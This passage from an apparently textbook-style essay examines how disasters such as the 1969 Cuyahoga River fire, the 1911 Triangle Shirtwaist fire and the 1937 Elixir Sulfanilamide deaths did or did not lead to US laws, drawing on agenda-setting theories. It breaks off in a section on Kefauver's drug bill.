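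## The Cuyahoga River fire and how an event gets its meaning

People could tell several causal stories about the Exxon Valdez spill. The idea comes from the political scientist Deborah Stone's *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), which argued that a bad condition becomes a political problem only when people see it as something humans caused and could change. The textbook section *Developing Causal Stories* lists her four types of story as accidental, intentional, inadvertent and mechanical.

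In an accidental story, nobody is at fault, as with a hurricane. In an intentional story, someone knowingly does harm, such as a company that chooses higher profits over controlling its pollution. In an inadvertent story, people cause harm that they don't intend but could have avoided with more care or knowledge. In a mechanical story, people or machines do harm by carrying out someone else's design, as when officials apply a rule without considering its effects.

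Someone who sees a fire as an accident may want only a better fire brigade. Someone who thinks it was deliberate will want penalties, and someone who blames neglect will want inspections or money for repairs. Officials and newspapers in Cleveland, Ohio, offered several such explanations within weeks of a fire on the Cuyahoga River in June 1969.

### A century of fires

The Cuyahoga winds slowly through Cleveland's industrial district to Lake Erie. Refineries and steelworks dumped oil in it for decades, driftwood piled up behind the bridge piers, and a spark from a passing tug or train could set the oil and wood alight. Stradling and Stradling (2015), in *Where the River Burned*, count at least ten fires serious enough to reach the newspapers, the earliest probably in 1868. Wittenberg (2019), in *Did a burning river really fuel landmark law's passage?*, counts a dozen or more before 1969.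 The exact number can't be determined because the press did not report every fire. One in 1941 is known only from a passing mention in an article about the Coast Guard's threat to prosecute polluters.

A fire in 1912 killed five men and made the national news. Another, in 1948, buckled a road bridge and disabled a railway bridge connecting two parts of a steel plant. The Chamber of Commerce then proposed daily patrols for oil slicks and a campaign against pouring flammable waste down the drain. It also planned to study whether the river held enough oil to collect at a profit. *Perceptions of the Burning River* (Stradling and Stradling, 2008) recounts that a Philadelphia refiner advised against sinking the oil with sand, because sand killed all animal life in the water. The *Cleveland Press* replied that this should not be much of a problem in the Cuyahoga.

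In November 1952 an oil slick caught fire beside a towing company's shipyard and destroyed three tugs and the dry docks. *Fables of the Cuyahoga* (Adler, 2002) reports that estimates of the loss ranged from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and that nobody died only because the fire began on a Saturday afternoon, when few employees were at work. An editorial in the *Press* demanded action, arguing that insurance rates would rise and shipowners would stop mooring in the river over the winter. Newspapers outside Cleveland almost entirely ignored the fire.

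Clevelanders blamed these fires on careless companies rather than fate. Fire officials inspected the waterfront and made most firms correct their violations. But the historian David Stradling told Wittenberg that the river "was just the setting". Clevelanders thought of the victims as shipowners, railways and factories, so they looked to fire prevention as the remedy.

### Half an hour in June 1969

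Shortly before noon on Sunday, June 22, 1969, oil and debris on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire under two railway trestles. Flames reportedly rose five storeys, but firefighters had the blaze under control within 30 minutes. Nobody was hurt, and the damage came to about $50,000. Photographers arrived too late to catch the flames. Cleveland's *Plain Dealer* gave the fire five paragraphs on page 11-C, under a headline about the damaged bridges.

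Mayor Carl Stokes heard about the fire on Monday morning and took about a dozen reporters, cameramen and officials on a tour of the river the same day. He showed them a broken city sewer that had been spilling sewage for a month, a chemical works, a pipe that a suburb had never connected to the nearby treatment plant, and finally a burnt trestle. He argued that Cleveland had inherited bad sewers and had no power over its suburbs or the state permits that allowed factories to discharge waste.

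The state disagreed. An engineer in its health department wrote that Cleveland had been "exceedingly laggard" in improving its sewers, and accused it of no longer running the boat that collected floating debris. The city replied that the boat was running but could not get under the trestles at the end of the navigable channel. It added that its treatment plants were late because state and federal matching funds had not arrived. A *Plain Dealer* editorial attacked the companies that dumped oil. The state could fine a company $500 a day for violating its permit, but the health department's director knew of no time it had.

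In Stone's terms, the city and the state accused each other of neglect, while the newspaper came closer to a story of intention. All three could argue their case partly because neither government ever found out what started the fire. The quarrel changed little in Cleveland. Stradling and Stradling found that the fire led to no new city programme and that no official lost a job over it. The city kept to its existing plan for spending a $100 million clean-up bond, which voters had approved by two to one in November 1968, seven months before the fire.

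### From local fire to national symbol

The fire might have stayed a local story. Three days later, the *New York Times* published an editorial on the deteriorating environment that discussed a mass death of fish in the Rhine but did not mention the Cuyahoga. Then, on August 1, *Time* magazine ran a short essay on polluted city rivers. It mentioned the fire in one sentence, above a photograph of a boat almost engulfed in flames. The photograph showed the 1952 fire, but the caption did not say so. It is unclear whether the editors used the older picture by mistake or deliberately.

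Chance also helped. *The Myth of the Cuyahoga River Fire*, from the podcast Distillations, notes that the issue was one of *Time*'s most popular because of its cover story about Senator Edward Kennedy, who had driven off a bridge in an accident that killed a young woman. Many people who bought the magazine for the scandal would also have seen the burning boat.

*National Geographic* featured the river in a December 1970 issue on the "ecological crisis", and a study group working for Ralph Nader opened its 1971 report on water pollution with the fire. The story became less accurate as people retold it. Some later accounts have the river burning for eight days, and the songwriter Randy Newman remembered watching the fire on television, although nobody filmed it. Carol Browner, who ran the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the 1990s, said she would never forget a photograph of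 the flames from the summer of 1969, but she was almost certainly remembering the picture from 1952.

The 1969 fire was much smaller than the one in 1952, so its size cannot explain its fame. Public concern about the environment had grown in between. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, on the dangers of pesticides, came out in 1962, and opinion polls in the late 1960s recorded a steep rise in concern about water pollution. Growing concern can't be the whole explanation, though. According to Distillations, the Buffalo River burned in 1968 and the Rouge River in Detroit in 1969, and neither became a national symbol. Cleveland had a spectacular photograph from an earlier fire and the first black mayor of a major American city. National reporters were already following him, and he wanted them to look at the river.

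The fire let people connect a chronic harm to a date, a place and, by mistake or not, a picture. As Adler told Wittenberg, "there was a new movement looking for a symbol". Clevelanders were slower to see the fire as one. In the months after it, hundreds of people, most of them schoolchildren, wrote to Stokes about the environment, but few mentioned the river. They were more worried about dirty air and the closed beaches on Lake Erie.

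The Cuyahoga River fire fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly. It was sudden, but it did little harm, and most Americans who heard about it did so at least six weeks later, alongside a picture of a different fire. It is closer to what Kingdon called a symbol that catches on, a meaning of "focusing event" that Birkland wanted to drop.

### Did the fire produce the Clean Water Act?

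In October 1972 Congress passed the Clean Water Act, which remains the main federal law against water pollution. The EPA has credited the fire with helping to bring about the act. In a 2001 Supreme Court dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Congress had passed it in response to the fire and similar events. The story still circulates. University of Cincinnati's *The burning river that fueled a US green movement* (2025) describes a BBC article that presents the river as the origin of the American environmental movement.

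Wittenberg put the claim to two people who had worked on the law. Tom Jorling had been the senior Republican aide on the Senate's water pollution subcommittee. He recalled that by June 1969 the committee already knew federal water law needed a complete overhaul, but had decided that this was too much for the current Congress and had to wait two years. Lester Edelman, then counsel to the House committee, remembered a series of disasters. "I can't frankly say that one event pushed us to get it done," he told her.

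Edelman thought an oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, had made a bigger impression on House members. The spill began in January 1969, and the committee sent him to see it. He watched the Coast Guard wash hundreds of oil-covered shorebirds and brought back to Washington a test tube of the oil for every committee member.

The spill was most directly relevant to the Water Quality Improvement Act of 1970, which made oil polluters jointly liable. Congress had failed to pass an earlier version of the bill in 1968 because members disagreed about whether and how to make polluters pay. Jorling described the Cuyahoga fire as one more oil incident in 1969 that added to the pressure on lawmakers. It is therefore more plausible to give the fire a small share of the credit for the 1970 act than for the much more ambitious act of 1972.

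Jorling and a Democratic colleague, Leon Billings, were meanwhile working on the larger reform. Existing federal law set standards for river water quality, but Jorling and Billings concluded that the government would have to regulate each source of pollution instead. The House was wary of taking on big industries and city governments, and preferred small changes to existing laws.

On December 23, 1970, President Nixon signed an executive order that created a national permit programme for water pollution under existing law. Many House members thought he was encroaching on Congress's authority. Edelman called this "the trigger" that got them to negotiate with the Senate. When the two chambers finally agreed on a bill, Nixon vetoed it as too expensive, and both overrode him by large majorities. In Kingdon's terms, a quarrel between the president and Congress opened the window from the politics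 stream, at a time when Senate staff already had a solution in mind.

Jorling and Edelman were speaking fifty years later, and people who draft laws may overestimate how much the drafting mattered. But the historical research supports them. According to *Where the River Burned*, Congress said little about the Cuyahoga while debating the act, because so many other American rivers were badly polluted too.

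An indirect influence is harder to rule out. In April 1970 Stokes told the Senate subcommittee about the fire while asking for more federal money for sewage works. The Environmental Law Institute's *Cuyahoga's Myths and Urban Justice* quotes one writer's conclusion that Stokes and his brother Louis, a congressman, "played a part" in the passage of the 1972 act. They may well have, but Carl Stokes was speaking for two national organisations of cities, and his prepared statement was mostly figures on municipal spending and debt, which he could have presented even if the river had never burned.

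The fire's clearest legislative result was modest. In 1970 Louis Stokes cited the fire in the House while arguing for a provision that would let the Army Corps of Engineers study and improve the Cuyahoga, including its water quality. Congress passed the provision as part of a larger bill. The Corps then concentrated on floods and erosion and did not report on sewers or industrial waste.

### Two political readings

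Adler, a law professor, accepts that the fire became a powerful symbol but thinks people drew the wrong lesson from it. The Cuyahoga had not burned for seventeen years before 1969. Its industrial and municipal users had formed a committee to monitor the water in 1963, the city had hired a boat to clear debris, and voters had approved the bond. *The Fable of Federal Environmental Regulation* (Adler, 2004) extends the argument to the whole country. By 1966 every state had some kind of water pollution law. The EPA's first national survey, in 1973, found that most major waterways had improved over the previous decade, at least in organic waste and bacteria. Adler concludes that Congress adopted many federal environmental laws for the wrong reasons, and that states and local governments should make more of the decisions.

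The decline in fires is good evidence that the surface held less oil and debris, but not that other pollution had fallen. A federal report in October 1968 still listed the Cuyahoga among the country's most heavily polluted rivers. Stradling and Stradling add that work funded by the bond had barely begun when the river burned, and would not have dealt with factories that discharged straight into the water.

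Some of Adler's own evidence also counts against relying on the states. He reports that Ohio's permits prevented Cleveland from enforcing its pollution rules against companies on the river. He also blames the federal government for rarely enforcing an 1899 law against dumping waste in navigable waters. But the federal government had a water pollution agency from 1965, so the states can't take all the credit for the decade of improvement.

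If Congress paid little attention to the fire, correcting its story does not undermine Congress's reasons for passing the act. Jorling's reason was that almost every river through a large city was polluted.

Stradling and Stradling argue that people outside the industrial district came to care about the river because fewer of them made their living from it. About 42 per cent of Cleveland's workers had manufacturing jobs in 1950. The city lost 60,000 such jobs over roughly the next two decades, and Standard Oil closed its refinery near the river in 1966. People whose wages no longer came from heavy industry could see the river as a ruined landscape instead of a workplace. Stradling and Stradling do not claim that this explains everything. It accounts better for the growth of the legend in the 1970s and 1980s than for its abrupt start in *Time*.

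The Stradlings also draw a different political conclusion from Adler, who thinks the legend helped to justify too much federal intervention. They think it hides how little attention the decline of the cities received. In *Where the River Burned*, they argue that cities needed a broader response that dealt with poverty and housing along with pollution, and that racial divisions and municipal boundaries prevented it. Around the first Earth Day, in April 1970, Stokes had similarly warned that the campaign for clean air and water might come at the expense of housing, food and clothing for the poor.

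### When an event widens the argument

Birkland now expects such disagreement after a large event. His earlier work implied that a disaster adds information about what went wrong, which leaves fewer plausible explanations and makes a remedy easier to choose. In his 2019 paper, he calls that view too mechanical. More information does not necessarily reduce ambiguity, and specialists may learn almost nothing new from a familiar kind of accident. He argues that large events become symbols, and each group can give them the meaning that best suits its aims.

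His main example is the attacks of September 11, 2001. The hijackers' method was fairly simple. They carried weapons such as box cutters through airport security and forced their way into cockpits whose doors did not lock. Congress addressed both passenger screening and cockpit doors, but the attacks did not narrow the aviation security debate to those two problems. It also covered better bomb detectors, tighter controls on airport employees and many other measures. Specialists had been discussing most of these for years, and had even considered that attackers might rush a cockpit.

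Interpretations varied even more outside aviation. Most political leaders and popular media presented the attacks as an assault on America and its values, and not mainly as a failure of airport security. That account supported changes to criminal law and intelligence gathering, and Congress's creation of the Department of Homeland Security in 2002. The commission that investigated the attacks mainly criticized the FBI and the CIA. It said less about lax airport security, although most observers knew that this had contributed to the plot's success. Birkland does not say that the resulting policies were bad, but he thinks it debatable whether the attacks focused discussion on what mattered most.

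September 11 was so large and shocking that it may exaggerate the effect. When investigators can trace a smaller accident to one faulty part, the argument may well narrow, as Birkland first supposed. He presents the new view as hypotheses to test.

Ambiguity can also help a bill to pass, because groups that disagree about the cause of a disaster may still compromise on a response. If the cause were clear, groups that would lose from the obvious remedy might resist it harder. Birkland suggests that this may have happened with mass shootings in the United States.

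He expects the range of proposals to shrink again as people find out which ones are feasible. After two students killed classmates and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, politicians and journalists blamed easy access to guns, violent entertainment, lax parents and a lack of money for prevention programmes. The Constitution made it hard for Congress to restrict entertainment, Congress did not run the schools, and the gun lobby could block serious gun control. Congress settled on harsher penalties and more money for school security and violence prevention. Those choices depended more on what Congress could pass than on any agreement about why the shooting had happened.

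## How inquiry and organised groups produced law after the Triangle fire

The Cuyahoga fire changed little in Cleveland. New York responded to the far deadlier Triangle fire of 1911 with an official inquiry that ran for about four years and led to 36 state laws.

The fire broke out late on Saturday afternoon, March 25, on the eighth floor of the Asch Building near Washington Square in Manhattan. The Triangle Waist Company, which made women's blouses called shirtwaists, occupied the top three of the building's ten floors, and about 600 people were at work there. Most of those on the eighth and tenth floors got out. On the ninth, workers found a stairway door locked. The fire escape collapsed under the people who tried to use it, the fire department's ladders were too short to reach the rest, and dozens jumped. The fire killed 146 people, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*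 counts 123 women and girls among them.

### What New York already knew

Triangle's workers had gone on strike in 1909 over safety, wages and hours, and their dispute became part of a citywide walkout by about 20,000 shirtwaist workers. *The Triangle Shirtwaist Factory Fire* (Murray, 2023) reports that the owners, Max Blanck and Isaac Harris, dismissed 150 union sympathisers and replaced them with new immigrants who spoke different languages and had trouble understanding one another. The strike did not make the factory's exits safer, but it gave the garment workers' union and its middle-class allies practice in working together.

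Specialists knew about the danger too. Robinson and Robinson (2016) recount in *Tragedy, Outrage & Reform Crimes That Changed Our World* that a fire-prevention expert who inspected the factory in 1909 worried about the crowding and recommended a fire drill, which the owners never held. The city's fire chief, Edward Croker, had told state legislators that tall workshop buildings had no protection against fire. But a fireman who inspected the Asch Building in October 1910 rated its fire escape and stairways "good".

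The building arguably met the legal standards of the time. It was 135 feet high, and the law required metal trim and floors of stone or concrete only in buildings of at least 150 feet. Floors of its size needed three staircases, but the city let the architect count the fire escape as the third. Factory doors had to open outwards only "where practicable", and the landings were too narrow for that. No law required sprinklers. But it was illegal to lock an exit during working hours.

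After the fire, the legislature created the New York State Factory Investigating Commission, which wrote in its *Preliminary Report of the Factory Investigating Commission* (1912) that the Asch Building, where the fire broke out, was "much better" than hundreds of others in the city. Developers had begun building such "loft" buildings about 25 years earlier to store and sell goods, and manufacturers moved in as land prices rose. The law limited the number of workers on a floor only by requiring 250 cubic feet of air for each, which high ceilings made easy to meet. The rules had fallen behind the way people used the buildings, much as in the threshold model of policy change.

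### The fire in Newark

New York also had a recent warning from across the Hudson River. On November 26, 1910, a worker cleaning a lamp with gasoline set off an explosion on the third floor of a four-storey factory in Newark, New Jersey. About 100 women were sewing undergarments on the floor above. Smoke and flames blocked their way out, and many jumped. There was a fire station across the street. According to Newark Public Library's *High Street Inferno Took 27 Lives but Helped Bring Reform* (1998), the foreman ran to the basement for an extinguisher instead of raising the alarm. Counts of the dead range from 25 to 27. Blanchard's *1910 — Nov 26, Fire, Asch building/glass factory* (2025) lists two journals from January 1911, one on insurance and one on fire protection, that both give 25.

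The Newark fire made national news, and Bush (2015) reports in *November 26* that more than 100,000 people came to the scene the next day. A month later a coroner's jury attributed the deaths to "misadventure and accident" and blamed nobody. Newark's newspapers, Board of Trade and trade unions all demanded reform. An article in Smithsonian Magazine somewhat understates this response when it contrasts the two fires and finds that Newark's produced no similar calls for safer workplaces. The city revised its building code in 1911, and New Jersey made factories hold fire drills. But these measures dealt only with buildings and fire, while most of New York's later laws covered other subjects.

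The Triangle fire killed almost six times as many people as the fire four months earlier, and it did so in front of a crowd in the country's largest city. Its scale must have mattered, but deadlier disasters had led to less. Robinson and Robinson point to the Iroquois Theatre fire of 1903, which killed 602 people. They think the political climate changed between 1903 and 1911, and they trace the change to Theodore Roosevelt, who brought his zeal for reform to the White House after President McKinley's assassination. This may explain why New York did more in 1911 than anyone had done in 1903, but it can't explain why two fires so close together had such different results. What people did in the weeks after the Triangle fire is more useful for explaining that difference.

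### From mourning to a commission

Within a week a women's suffrage group held a rally at Cooper Union, a college in Manhattan. Its banner listed locked doors and inadequate fire escapes as conditions that male voters had failed to change. Croker sent the audience a note saying the deaths came down to "dollars and cents against human lives". On April 2 the National Women's Trade Union League held a meeting at the Metropolitan Opera House, and three days later the garment workers' union led a funeral procession through the rain. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission* puts the marchers at over 100,000 and the spectators at 400,000.

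The opera house meeting had a more lasting result than the procession. It led to a Committee on Safety, whose civic leaders, clergy, teachers and reformers collected information on fire hazards and lobbied the legislature in Albany. Murray writes that they formed it because the authorities had failed to hold anyone accountable. The owners' acquittal can't have been the reason, because the committee formed before their arrest on April 12 and almost nine months before the verdict.

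The committee asked the state for a thorough investigation. The Fifth Avenue Association, a group of merchants and property owners, supported the request, though it might not have supported a bill with specific costs. A fire also happened to damage the state capitol a few days after the Triangle fire, and the Department of Labor's account suggests that this made legislators more receptive.

Frances Perkins ran the New York Consumers' League, which campaigned for better working conditions. She was nearby on March 25 and saw people jump. When she pressed Governor John Dix to act, he advised her to talk to Tammany Hall, the Democratic organisation that controlled New York City politics. Two Tammany men led the legislature, Robert Wagner as majority leader in the Senate and Alfred E. Smith as majority leader in the Assembly.

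Robinson and Robinson argue that Tammany's leaders saw worker safety as a way to improve the organisation's reputation and attract more voters while the public was angry. Wagner and Smith may also have cared about worker safety. Both had sold newspapers as boys to help support their families, and Smith had left school after his father died. The two motives led to the same votes, so the voting record can't show which was stronger. But a party that expected to gain from reform had a reason to continue with it even if public anger faded.

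### How the inquiry kept the window open

On June 30, 1911, Dix signed the act creating the Factory Investigating Commission. It had nine unpaid members: two senators, three members of the Assembly and four people the governor chose, among them the national labour leader Samuel Gompers and Mary Dreier of the Women's Trade Union League. Wagner became chairman and Smith vice-chairman. The commission could demand books and papers and compel witnesses to attend. It had only $10,000 to spend, but it could accept donations. The Committee on Safety and one commissioner provided free offices.

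In the autumn a staff of eight to ten inspectors visited 1,836 workplaces in five weeks, and 222 witnesses testified. The *Second Report of the Factory Investigating Commission* (1913) adds 1,338 workplaces and 259 witnesses for 1912. Several investigators took jobs in canneries to see the conditions. The commissioners inspected about 50 factories in person, and Murray describes how employers tried to hide child workers in sheds and lifts during surprise visits.

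Perkins took the commissioners on some of these visits, carried out investigations and testified. Robinson and Robinson describe her as the commission's executive secretary, but in its reports the commission names Frank Tierney as secretary and thanks Perkins among many outside helpers.

Kingdon's policy windows close when attention moves on. In their first report, the commissioners warned against relying on a "momentary or spasmodic awakening", because conditions would relapse once its cause had passed. The act required that report by February 1912, so factory safety was due to return to the legislature nearly a year after the fire, even if newspapers had lost interest. The legislature then extended the inquiry more than once. Each round of hearings gave reporters something new to write about, and the legislature's leaders had heard the evidence before they voted on the bills.

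The inquiry also examined health hazards, which its mandate covered along with fire. At the first public hearing, the chief counsel, Abram Elkus, called unsanitary conditions the "less obvious but greater menace". In its first report, the commission explained that fires make an impression because people see their effects at once, while bad air and long hours do their damage unnoticed. Researchers working with the commission traced 275 cases of lead poisoning in New York City. Of the 359 chemical plants that its investigators visited, only 41 had fans to remove poisonous gases and dust. These findings did not concern the Triangle factory, but the commission would not have made them without the fire.

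In the autumn of 1912 the commission sent about thirty draft bills to several thousand people, including employers, and then held seven hearings on them. More than twenty cannery owners attended one of the hearings with lawyers. Employers could call witnesses and cross-examine the commission's inspectors. The consultation gave opponents a chance to weaken the bills, but it also let the commission correct impractical clauses and learn the main objections before the legislature debated them.

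Governments can also use an inquiry to let anger cool, and a narrow inquiry may end the matter. The Newark jury considered who was to blame for one fire, and once it decided that nobody was, it had nothing more to discuss. New York's commission investigated what was wrong with factories in general, so it didn't need to blame anyone. Its first report said that the waste of life was not intentional wrongdoing but had "simply been nobody's business".

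### What the laws required

The earliest result was the Sullivan-Hoey law of 1911, which clarified which city departments were responsible for fire safety and led to a Bureau of Fire Prevention in New York City. Robinson and Robinson say that the commission's report helped to justify the bureau, but the report dates from March 1912, after the law, and includes a lawyer's comments on the law.

Accounts of how many state laws followed vary widely. Robinson and Robinson give 15. The Department of Labor says in one place that 13 of the commission's 17 bills passed, and in another that there were 20 laws on safety and health. The commission's 1915 report lists 8 laws for 1912, 25 for 1913 and 3 for 1914, or 36 in total. Mission US's *Results of the New York State Factory Investigating Commission, 1915* (2020), a version for schools, includes only 20 of the 1913 laws, leaving out those on elevators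 and foundries, among others.

| Year | Laws | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 8 | Registration of factories; fire drills; automatic sprinklers; removal of rubbish; a smoking ban; medical examinations for children before they started work; washing facilities where workers handled poisons; no work for women in the four weeks after childbirth |
| 1913 | 25 | Fire alarms; better fire escapes and exits; limits on the number of people in a building; rules on ventilation, lighting, toilets and accident prevention; limits on night work for women in factories; no children under 14 in cannery sheds or in factory work done in tenements; a reorganised Department of Labor |
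| 1914 | 3 | Sanitation in shops; a 54-hour week for women in shops across the state; a 48-hour week for shop workers aged 14 and 15, with no work after 6 p.m. |

Only about seven of the 36 laws dealt mainly with fire. In a June 1913 article quoted on the web page *1911 — March 25, Fire, Triangle Shirtwaist Company, Asch Bldg*, Elkus wrote that the reorganisation of the Department of Labor was even more important than the specific safety measures. Earlier labour law had tried to put every requirement into the statute. Some clauses were too rigid for the variety of industries they covered, and others, such as the requirement for adequate ventilation, were too vague to enforce. The 1913 law created an Industrial Board that could write detailed rules for each industry and revise them without a new act of the legislature.

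Politics affected the timing. Most of the laws passed in 1913, after William Sulzer, a Democrat who supported the commission, became governor and Smith became Speaker of the Assembly.

### The trial and the idea of a cause

Blanck and Harris went on trial for manslaughter in December 1911, over the death of a worker named Margaret Schwartz. Prosecutors chose such a serious charge partly because a first offence under the labour law carried a fine of only $50. Most conditions at Triangle were normal for the industry, so the case depended on the locked door. Judge Thomas Crain told the jurors they could convict only if the owners had known the door was locked at the time of the fire. Crain had once had to resign as the city's tenement house commissioner after a fire killed twenty people. The jury acquitted the owners in less than two hours. One juror said afterwards that he believed the door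 had been locked, but couldn't find that the owners knew.

Prosecutors brought the owners to trial again in March 1912 over another victim, but a second judge stopped the trial because the law forbade trying them twice for the same offence. Twenty-three families sued and eventually settled for $75 per death. Insurers paid the owners about $400 per victim.

*Smithsonian Magazine* credits outrage at the acquittal with increasing demand for regulation. The outrage may have helped the 1912 bills, but the commission had already been working for months.

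Suing was difficult because the courts let employers argue that workers had accepted the risks of the job, or that a fellow worker had caused the injury. In 1910 New York had partly replaced this system with a workers' compensation law, which made employers in dangerous trades pay for injuries without proof of fault. On March 24, 1911, the day before the fire, the state's highest court struck the law down in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway*. The judges called it "plainly revolutionary" and held that it took employers' property without due process. A speaker at the Cooper Union rally said that if the constitution did not allow the protection of workers' lives, people would have to smash it. In November 1913 voters approved a constitutional amendment that allowed the legislature to require workers' compensation.

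In a 1995 article that Murray cites, the legal historian Arthur McEvoy argues that the fire changed common-sense ideas of causation. Courts had looked for a direct, mechanical connection between an individual employer and an injury, so Schwartz's family would have had to prove that she died because of the locked door and not her co-workers' panic. McEvoy argues that the spectacle of the fire made it easier to see the workplace itself as the cause.

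In November 1911, in the criminal case over the fire, Judge Thomas O'Sullivan let prosecutors argue that a factory full of flammable scraps was a public nuisance, although lawyers had until then treated factories as private spaces. But opinion had begun to change before the fire. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015) notes that by 1910 some judges and juries were siding with injured workers, and that companies had started to favour weak compensation laws to limit what they might owe. Ranney's *The Burdens of All* (2021) dates the origins of shared accident costs to between 1870 and 1920. The fire probably spread ideas that reformers and some judges already held, rather than creating them.

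### Counter-attack and enforcement

The legislature removed Sulzer from office in 1913, which weakened the commission's main supporters. Employers' groups then accused the commission of making sensational charges and using inexperienced investigators, and predicted that the new code would drive businesses out of the state. Their allies introduced bills to narrow the legal definition of a factory and to give enforcement to local authorities. According to the library record of McGuire (1915), *Report by Laurence M.D. McGuire of the Factory Investigating Commission*, commission member Laurence McGuire also dissented from its 1915 proposals to rewrite the labour law and merge the city's inspection departments.

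On March 26, 1915, four years and a day after the fire, a coalition of groups held a public meeting against the bills. Many of the bills passed anyway, but Governor Charles Whitman vetoed all but one. As district attorney, Whitman had watched the Triangle fire and prosecuted the factory's owners.

Enforcement was a more persistent weakness. In 1912 the state's Department of Labor had a total budget of about $320,000 and was responsible for more than 40,000 factories, some of which its inspectors visited less than once a year. Robinson and Robinson think that Tammany, which still needed business support, settled on "strong laws but weak enforcement". They cite Blanck, who in 1913 chained the doors of a new factory with 150 women inside and paid a fine of $20 or $25, depending on the account.

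After a fire at the Diamond factory in Brooklyn in November 1915, Perkins and the Committee of Safety sent Whitman a statement about the state's failure to enforce the labour law. The Online Books Page's *More about New York (State). Industrial Commission* lists the statement under 1916. In 1958 a fire in another loft building, a few blocks from the Asch Building, killed 24 people.

Work in the United States has become much safer over the long term. Robinson and Robinson compare about 1,000 work deaths a week in 1911 with about 90 a century later. They estimate that a worker's yearly risk of dying on the job fell from 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 69,000, but they divided deaths by the whole population instead of the number of workers, so both estimates are too low. The decline is still real, but fire never caused most workplace deaths, and changes in industry, medicine and federal law also contributed.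 Counting deaths in New York factories before and after 1913 would be a better test of these laws.

### How much the fire changed

New York would probably have passed some of these laws without the fire. Illinois had already appointed a commission on occupational disease and Massachusetts one on factory inspection, and New York's commissioners consulted an expert from Wisconsin's new industrial commission. The fire contributed most to the creation of New York's commission, which the legislature set up in direct response within about three months. It contributed least to workers' compensation, which the state had adopted in 1910 and a court had struck down the day before the fire. The breadth of the laws owed more to the commission's mandate and the people who ran it than to the fire.

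Comparing two fires can't show exactly how much each of these factors mattered. The Newark fire killed fewer people, happened under a different state government and, as far as the record shows, led to no general inquiry into factories. It might have led to more reform if it had killed 146 people.

The commission's later work suggests that an inquiry wasn't enough by itself either. The commission went on to investigate wages, but New York did not pass a minimum-wage law, while other states were adopting them for women and children. *The New York Factory Investigating Commission and the Minimum Wage Movement* (1971) counts eight states that had followed Massachusetts by 1913. The commission still had the same powers, but the fire was several years in the past and low pay had not caused it.

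## Thalidomide and how a stalled bill passes

New York's commission wrote its bills after the Triangle fire had put factories on the agenda. The main American drug laws, passed in 1938 and 1962, began as bills that had already stalled in Congress when a drug disaster became news. Some clauses in each law dealt with the disaster, but many did not.

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, a study of the 1938 law, Carpenter and Sin (2007) note that scholars commonly trace new regulation to a tragedy or scandal. In this "tragedy narrative", a shocking event shows the harm an unregulated market can do, the public protests, and politicians respond with a law. The narrative is an alternative to capture theory, which holds that regulation mainly serves the companies it covers. It explains why politicians act, but not where the text of the law comes from.

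### The Elixir deaths and the law of 1938

The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, prohibited adulterated and mislabelled drugs but let companies sell new ones without testing them. In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced a replacement bill, which Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials had drafted with government lawyers and three outside advisers. Cavers, one of the advisers, called the next five years "a campaign of attrition" in his paper *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*.

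Almost every congressional district had a business that the bill would affect. Apple growers, for example, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on lead and arsenic residues. In 1936 the bill failed because the House wanted the Federal Trade Commission, rather than the FDA, to police advertising. Few voters followed the debate. Cavers found that the *New York Times* had put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He thought the press was afraid of losing advertising.

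In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid version of a drug that doctors had used safely in tablet and powder form. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the company had checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. Cavers puts the deaths at at least 73, while Lehnhard (1973), in *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, gives 107.

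Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, reports that the FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The agency could seize the product only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to seize it.

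Copeland's bill might not have prevented the deaths either. Cavers points out that the bill would have let the FDA seize the Elixir as a dangerous drug, but only once it was on sale. Copeland and a colleague in the House therefore proposed that manufacturers show a new drug to be safe before selling it. Congress added this requirement to Copeland's bill and passed it in June 1938. The rest of the act covered subjects unrelated to the Elixir, such as cosmetics and food standards.

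Daniel Carpenter later credited the law mainly to the FDA. According to a review in Asterisk of his book *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that the agency and its allies in Congress shaped how people understood the disaster. The deaths received limited coverage because most of the victims were black men, and sympathy grew only after a government report highlighted the death of a young white girl. Ballentine, however, notes that many of the victims were children with sore throats. The FDA had been pressing for a new law for four years before the Elixir went on sale, so its political skill cannot fully explain why the law passed.

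### Kefauver's bill on drug prices

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, began hearings on the price of prescription drugs. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) gives the example of Orinase, a diabetes drug that cost one cent a tablet to make and sold for 14 cents. Its manufacturer had set the price to match insulin's. Kefauver thought competition was weak partly because doctors chose the drugs and patients paid for them. He also blamed American patents, which protected the molecule itself, while many other countries protected only the method of making it.

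After 17 months of hearings, Kefauver introduced a bill, S. 1552, in 1961. A company would have had three years of exclusive sales before having to license its drug to competitors for a fee of 8 per cent. A slightly altered version of an old drug would have needed to work better than the original to get a patent. The bill also required truthful advertising, simple generic names and proof that new drugs worked.

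Kefauver was not the only person who wanted proof of efficacy. The National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974) is an interview with the lawyer who drafted drug bills for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which included the FDA. Ellenbogen recalled that the department was already considering the requirement when its officials mentioned it at Kefauver's hearings, and that Kefauver then put it in his bill. His interviewer, the historian Richard McFadyen, suspected that Kefauver had prompted the department to act. Either way, the proposal predates the American alarm about thalidomide.

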